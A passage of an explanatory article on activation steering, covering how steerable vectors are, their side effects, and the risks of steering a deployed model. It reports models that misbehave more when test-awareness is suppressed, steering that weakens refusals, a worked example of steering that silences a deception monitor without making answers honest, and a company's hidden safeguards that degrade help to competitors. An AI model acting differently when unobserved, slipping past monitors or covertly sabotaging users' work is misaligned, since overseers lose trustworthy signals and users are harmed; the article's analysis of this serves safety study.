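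Across all models, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it stayed at 0.74 after correcting for differences between datasets or between layers. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability, so the ratio can be used to rank candidates, but they still need testing. Steerability is also an average across inputs, so a vector with a high ratio can still have the opposite of its intended effect on many of them.

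To understand why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction. A low ratio therefore probably means the texts did not isolate the concept.

All of these measures need labels, because they use activations from texts that do and don't show the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists predicting steerability from a description alone as a long-term aim.

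An engineer might get around this by using an atlas to sort ordinary sentences by whether they activate the features in a query. The two groups could then serve as labelled texts for computing the ratio from the subject model's activations. This method is untested, and errors in the atlas would put some sentences in the wrong group. The ratio would also describe the difference between those groups, which may not match the mapped direction.

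### Trading strength for fluency

The table illustrates a strength sweep with invented numbers. The harmonic mean combines fluency with the share of outputs that show the concept, as in Shafran and Geva's score.

| λ | Outputs with the concept | Fluency (0 to 1) | Harmonic mean | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 70% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.93 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 62% |
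| 6 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 40% |
| 8 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 5% |

An engineer who looks only at the faithfulness score would choose λ = 8, where the score is about 95 but most of the text is broken. The harmonic mean is highest at λ = 4, but by then the model solves 8 percentage points fewer maths problems. Checking only fluency would miss this loss, because a wrong calculation can still be fluent. If the engineer can accept a loss of only 2 points, λ has to stay below 4, and λ = 3 is worth testing.

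The result also depends on whether the concept and fluency scores are combined before or after averaging across outputs. Suppose the concept is dogs, and half of the outputs are gibberish about dogs while the other half are fluent text about something else. Concept and fluency both average 0.5, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.5, although no output is both fluent and about dogs. Taking the harmonic mean for each output first and then averaging gives 0.

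### What 23 methods damaged

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 500 concepts came from a list of Gemma Scope features, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses for each. A language model rated how clearly the steered answers expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

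Eleven further scores measured side effects on fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, knowledge, maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the score's range and averaged all eleven. For example, a fall from 60% to 50% on the knowledge test counts as 0.10, and a fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.6 counts as 0.20.

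Every activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than a prompt written for the concept also did more damage. A-PSR, which learns directions for every layer and adjusts their strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively.

The prompt's advantage doesn't depend on weighting all eleven scores equally. When the researchers drew a million random sets of weights, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights were concentrated on a few scores, it was unbeaten in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

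Steering with a single SAE feature did worse than steering with a difference of means. The table shows changes on English prompts for 50 concepts, in points on scales from 0 to 2. The random control is a difference of means computed after shuffling the labels.

| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
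| 2B, SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2B, random control | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 9B, SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 9B, random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Steering with SAE features outperformed the random control, but it reduced relevance by about as much as it increased concept expression, or more. This is a poor result, given that the concepts came from an SAE feature list. Choosing the feature that best separated labelled texts didn't help, with gains of 0.11 and 0.19.

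These results suggest that single features from the concept atlas may steer weakly even before a map adds its own errors, because the atlas's SAE is for the same layer of the base version of the smaller model. However, Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for all concepts, which may understate what a well-tuned feature can do. Puri and colleagues instead combined several features per query and kept the best strength they found.

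The damage went beyond relevance and fluency. On these English prompts, A-PSR lowered the smaller model's relevance by about 0.24 of the range and its fluency by 0.03. The average loss across all eleven scores was 0.11, so the other nine, which include abilities such as knowledge and maths as well as safety, must have fallen by roughly 0.10 on average. The same estimate for the larger model is 0.13. The methods that did least damage by one score often weren't the best by another, and the ranking by refusal of harmless requests was especially different from the others.

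The researchers chose each method's strength for the best overall score, so the random control's small losses don't show that steering along random directions is harmless. Hsu and colleagues found much larger losses when they steered along random directions with learned strengths. Accuracy averaged over 11 tasks fell by 8 to 33 percentage points.

Steering also had worse side effects on prompts in other languages. For the difference of means in the smaller model, the concept gain was still 0.31 on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, but the relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. An engineer who checked only for the concept would miss these larger losses.

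### When the model becomes an agent

The right strength can also change with the setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, varied λ in ordinary chat and in agent tasks, where the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. For each setting, Pinto estimated the half-effect strength, at which steering reaches half of its full effect.

Three models needed less steering as agents than in chat, with half-effect strengths at 36 to 69% of their chat values. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the value fell from 2,320 in chat to 1,434 as an agent. Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear change. Only Llama 3.1 8B needed more steering as an agent, by about a fifth (5.9 instead of 4.8), and this increase is no longer statistically clear under a stricter rule about which strengths to include.

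For one direction in Qwen2.5 7B, the strength needed for half of the full effect was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in agent tasks. At λ = 25, an engineer would therefore get less than half of the full effect in chat and more than half in agent tasks. Testing both settings at a single strength doesn't reveal this shift. This direction's effect in agent tasks was ten times its effect in chat at one strength, but only 0.84 times at another.

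Incoherent text can also distort the estimate. In OLMo 2 7B, one direction's effect in agent tasks was almost complete at λ = 30 but had vanished at λ = 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. The curve fitted to these data suggested that the agent needed far stronger steering than chat did, but the measured effect crossed one half at a slightly lower strength than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions.

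### Tests to run before trusting a direction

- **Random directions of equal size.** Steer with at least five random directions of the same length, and tune them as carefully as the real one. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for the language of a maths question gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, but random vectors of the same size reached 62.4%. Only the difference of 3.5 points is evidence for the direction. For a mapped direction, also send random queries through the map.

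- **Unseen prompts.** Fix λ first, then test on new prompts from the setting where the model will run, including other languages if users will write in them. Count how many prompts improve, stay the same and get worse. Even if none of 100 prompts backfires, the true rate could be 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%.

- **Both signs of λ.** A positive λ should add the concept to neutral text, and a negative λ should reduce it in text that already has it. The sign also helps explain side effects. Yang and colleagues found that some weak pushes improved scores on a knowledge test, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the concept itself affected the test, since a general effect of weak disturbance wouldn't depend on the sign.

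- **Capabilities and refusals.** Run the same knowledge, maths and instruction-following questions with and without steering. Do the same with harmful and harmless requests, even if the direction is about gardening.

- **Long outputs.** Generate answers as long as the ones users will get, including several turns of conversation or tool use, and read them to the end, since small early errors can grow.

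Researchers have run some of these tests on mapped directions. Murphy and Brostow tested on unseen words and compared the results with those from random directions and from maps fitted on shuffled word pairs. Sadeghi and Becker tested on new questions and compared steering toward "I don't know" with steering along random directions at the same level of disturbance. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested both adding and removing a mapped refusal direction, and compared the results with those from a random direction sent through the same map.

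*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moved vectors from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion and compared them with the larger model's own vectors, sample by sample and at several strengths. This shows whether a moved vector acts like the larger model's own, but not whether either is reliable. If both backfire on the same input, that counts as agreement.

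Nobody seems to have published a broad capability test of a mapped direction, or a test of whether a mapped direction for an unrelated topic changes what a model refuses. Long outputs also seem to be untested. Sadeghi and Becker limited the "I don't know" answers to 24 tokens, and Puri and colleagues scored continuations of 50 or 100 tokens. These outputs are too short to show whether a steered model stays coherent through a long answer or an agent task.

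## Risks of controlling a deployed model this way

Steering has practical advantages for a company that runs a model for the public. It needs no retraining, and an engineer can switch it off at once. Adding one vector at one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a millionth of the computation the model does for each token. The company can also log the steering as a named concept with its settings, such as "gardening, λ = 20, layer 12".

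The alternatives also have drawbacks. Nguyen, arguing for Guide Labs' product, points out that fine-tuning a model to suppress one behaviour can degrade others unnoticed, and that prompting doesn't reveal which internal mechanism produced the result.

Switching steering off affects only future tokens. Text the steered model has already written stays in its context and keeps influencing it. Switching steering off also does not undo actions a steered agent has already taken, such as sending an email. The steering log records only what the engineer added, so the company still has to measure the effects.

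### Public demonstrations and release tests

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet whose Golden Gate Bridge feature was turned up. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Users opened this version by clicking a bridge logo, so they knew they were talking to an altered model. Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a trial interface for steering some of Claude's features. On the sign-up form, it barred them from using the interface in production systems or customer-facing apps.

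Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering was reliable enough for serious use, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Accuracy on a general knowledge test held up fairly well for all 29 features at steering strengths between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range.

Within the range, the results were mixed. Turning up a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. But raising a "Gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. Their tests were all multiple-choice. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have added unintended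 effects.

Anthropic has since used steering in pre-release tests to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Unlike monitoring, which only uses a direction to score activations, steering changes the model's output. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed features related to test awareness in that model in 2025, it mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar result for a 2026 model, with modest increases in cooperation with misuse.

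Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes an experiment with three vectors related to test awareness, which researchers computed from contrasting prompts. In 200 test scenarios, they subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to about 1% of a typical activation's length. One vector came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching. Subtracting it reduced the model's mentions of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour, such as accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

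None of these cases is known to have used a direction mapped from another model. Experiments with mapped directions have shown that steering a behaviour can become much less effective after transfer, and that people can move a refusal direction between open-weight models. The other risks below are inferences from how the atlas method works or from experiments with a model's own directions.

### One wrong name in many models

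Many models share a concept atlas, which saves work but also exposes them all to its mistakes. If a query contains a wrongly described feature, each subject model's map carries that feature's direction into the model.

An error in an atlas entry affects every model steered with it. Suppose a company runs three models, and a separate team builds a steering vector for each, with a 5% chance of getting the concept wrong. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three vectors are wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. That chance rises to 5% if all three vectors come from a single atlas entry that has a 5% chance of being wrong. Comparing the models wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all three would shift in the same way.

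The "Gender bias awareness" feature shows what such an error could look like. An engineer who trusted the name and turned the feature up to reduce bias would have increased bias instead. Anthropic's label, like those in the atlas, describes only what activates the feature. If an atlas contained the feature under this name, the error could carry over to every model aligned to that atlas, except where the map lost the feature. Nobody seems to have documented a case of this, but the risk follows from how the map works.

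Sharing an atlas also makes errors easier to correct. Someone can fix the atlas entry once and recompute the vectors for every model, provided the company has recorded which atlas version each vector came from. Testing steered text from each subject model would catch many wrong names before release. The judge in that test should read the text instead of relying on the atlas features.

### Maps that go out of date

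A map fits only one version of one model. If the developer trains the model further, the directions inside it can shift, and the stored steering vector may no longer match them.

Suppose the direction for dogs was (1, 0) and further training turns it by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87). The old vector now has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the new one, so adding it pushes only half as far toward dogs. It also pushes by 0.87 in a perpendicular direction, which may affect something else. The software reports no error because the vector still has the right number of entries, and the log still records "dogs" at the same strength.

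Light fine-tuning probably moves most directions much less than this. But Puri and colleagues fitted a separate map for each version of Llama they used, so their scores don't show how well an old map works after an update.

The model can change within one conversation. When a safety classifier in the Claude apps detects certain topics, the request passes from Fable 5 to an Opus model. A company steering a service built like this would need a separate steering vector for each model and software that switches vectors whenever the model changes.

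The company can prevent most of these failures by storing each vector with the exact model version it was made for and having the software block its use with any other. After an update, it can rerun the sentence-ranking test and a fixed set of steered prompts. Refitting the map also takes fairly little data, since about 50,000 sentences gave most of the quality in the atlas experiments.

### Weakened safeguards

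Steering toward a harmless concept can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Steering can unexpectedly change other safety-related behaviour. Researchers computed emotion vectors for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, from stories about characters who felt those emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, by hugobowne, reports that steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering toward negative ones reduced them. A company that wanted a more cheerful assistant could easily miss the increase if it checked only the tone of the replies.

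A steered model can still write fluently when its safeguards have weakened. In the Mythos 5 tests, the steering was weak enough that Anthropic found negligible loss of output quality, yet one vector clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The model's reasoning often included a concern that the final answer ignored or left out. So anyone who checks only for warnings in the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the safeguard still works.

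The researchers also steered with five unrelated vectors, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Some of these changed the misalignment score by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from any disturbance to the model, regardless of the vector's meaning. Help with weapons and other behaviours that were almost absent without steering stayed rare in every condition. This suggests that weak steering doesn't remove every safeguard, but the test covered only one model and one very small steering strength.

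Yang and colleagues found that side effects on safety generally grow with the steering strength λ. A company should therefore run its safety tests at the strength it will use and repeat them if it raises λ.

### Models that notice or counteract steering

Later layers can partly undo the steering, and the model's next words also depend on the steered text it has already produced. If that text has drifted away from the user's question, the model may return to the question. Steering that works for 50 tokens could therefore fade in a longer answer.

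In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway, wrote that its answer had gone off topic and started over, even though the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being steered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, added a concept vector in some trials, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The models had been told what to look for, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also rise as models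 improve.

Interfering with a model while it works can also disrupt its reasoning. Anthropic developed safeguards that modified Claude's capabilities during use, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. The launched version didn't increase those signs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the prototypes used steering vectors, so this is only indirect evidence about steering.

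Resistance to steering is sometimes desirable, because it can let a model return to the user's question after an engineer steers it badly. But resistance also makes control less predictable, especially if a model resists on some prompts and not on others.

### Steering and monitoring with the same direction

If a company uses the same direction both to reduce deception and to detect it, steering changes the monitor's reading directly, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour.

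Steering can stop a monitor from detecting deception without making the model's answers more honest. Suppose deception shows up in an activation as (4, 2), and the monitor raises an alarm when the first number is above 2. An engineer subtracts 4 from the first number to make the model more honest, which leaves (0, 2) and stops the alarm. But the second number still carries part of the concept, and later layers may use it to produce the same deceptive answer.

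Steering Claude Opus 4.6 reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but Zvi reports that, by at least some measures, the steering had little effect on unspoken awareness. Counting only the mentions would therefore overstate how well the steering worked.

Anthropic used the same three vectors for steering and monitoring in Mythos 5, but in separate experiments. It used them as probes on unsteered transcripts and judged the steering by what the model wrote and did, which avoids the circular reading in the example. The probes still weren't enough on their own. They gave similar scores to ordinary use and to tests built from real coding sessions, while written descriptions of the activations and the model's own follow-up ratings indicated clearly more test awareness in the tests. The correlations between these measures were positive but small.

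With an atlas, even two different directions may not be independent, because both depend on the same feature descriptions and the same map. A separate model that reads the finished text is a better check. Monitoring a layer before the steering also helps, because the steering can affect that layer only through text the model has already written. Neither check is perfect, but both can fail for different reasons than the steering does.

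### Hidden steering by the company running the model

Users can't see a model's activations, so they can't tell whether someone has added a vector to them. The clearest public dispute about hidden changes of this kind began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Claude Fable's original system card, reproduced in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The safeguards would make Fable less effective on such requests through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and they would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The list doesn't show which methods were used, so the case establishes that there was hidden interference with answers, but not that steering vectors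 caused it.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. In its revised system card, dated 11 June, it replaced them with a handover to an Opus model and a notice to the user.

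*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the system card, points out that people trying to evade a visible safeguard can test which requests trigger it, so the company has to block a wider range of requests, including many legitimate ones. That was an argument for secrecy, but the review concludes that secrecy was worse because any strange answer could make users suspect sabotage. If a service secretly interfered with 0.03% of a million daily requests, it would affect 300. Visibly blocking ten times as many would affect 3,000, but users would know that nobody had secretly weakened the answers to the other 997,000.

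The same review notes that every developer already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training. Steering a model during use also lets a company treat users differently. The company could apply a vector only to certain customers, topics or dates and remove it afterwards, and outsiders who tested the model at another time would not detect the steering.

The most direct evidence of risk is for steering that changes a model's political slant. In Claude 3 Sonnet, raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% (apparently percentage points). It also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 4%. A company steering a model on one subject could therefore unintentionally change its answers on another. These tests measured the model's multiple-choice answers,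 so they don't show that steering would change what users believe.

In the Golden Gate demonstration, the steered model recommended paying the bridge toll as a way to spend $10. A company could presumably steer a model to recommend its product in the same way, using a weaker push that is harder to notice. It could also plausibly make a companion chatbot sound more attached to a user who wants to leave. Neither example is evidence that a company has done this.

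A hidden system prompt could produce much of the same slant. In a small comparison, Anthropic found that prompts and steering had similar intended and unintended effects on political answers. Steering is harder to expose, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt, but a vector contains no text. But steering is easy to record, so an auditor with access to the logs could see which vectors a company used, when, how strongly and for whom. Such an audit is reliable only if the logs are complete and the concept names are accurate.

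### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act doesn't mention steering vectors, but its ban on manipulation could apply to them. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when three further conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
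- It causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- It causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This article doesn't ban steering merely because it is hidden. A vector that makes replies more formal would clearly fall outside the ban. A slight preference for one brand of coffee probably would too, because the likely harm is small and the Act's recitals exempt common, legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. Steering that pushed people in debt toward ruinous loans would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

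Article 50 of the Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Neither duty requires a company to tell users that it is steering the model. EU consumer law, however, treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as misleading if this is likely to affect a consumer's purchasing decisions. That could cover a paid slant toward a product, whether it came from a vector, a prompt or training.

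Any of these cases would be difficult to prove, because steered text looks like any other text. A regulator would probably need the company's logs or access to the model, as well as evidence of the effect on users.

### Cheap transfer and open weights

Puri and colleagues estimate that aligning a new model to an existing atlas takes 10 to 100 times fewer resources than interpreting it from scratch. This saving would also help people who want to misuse a model. Anyone who has a model's weights can change its activations, including along a transferred refusal direction.

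Transfer mainly reduces the work of steering each additional model. It doesn't give these people an entirely new ability, because they can already fine-tune an open model or compute a vector inside it. A company that keeps its weights private is less exposed, since ordinary users can only send the model text. Selling access to steering increases the exposure, which may be why Anthropic's trial form banned attempts to bypass Claude's training and allowed Anthropic to monitor how developers used the interface. Developers who release a model's weights can't monitor its use or withdraw it afterwards, so they should test its safety on the assumption that users can steer it.

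### An 85% success rate at scale

If steering succeeds on 85% of replies, a service that steers a million replies a day will have 150,000 failures a day. When the aim is a friendlier style, these failures do little harm because some users just get a neutral answer. Any side effects of the steering direction could also affect all million replies.

The number of harmful answers that get past steering depends on how many the model would give without it. If a model gives a million replies a day and one in 1,000 would be harmful without steering, then steering that stops 85% of those 1,000 harmful replies leaves 150 a day. This estimate assumes that failures are random, but people who want a harmful answer will rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of getting past the steering, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or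 about 80%.

The atlas experiment scored 85, but it used short texts and the best steering strength for each concept, so the score doesn't show that steering would work even 85% of the time in a real service. To allow no more than 10 failures in a million replies, steering would have to work 99.999% of the time.

A company can get closer to that figure by adding a separate filter. If the filter catches 99% of the 150,000 replies on which steering fails, 1,500 remain. But a filter that relies on the same atlas entry as the steering may miss many of these replies, so far more than 1,500 could remain.
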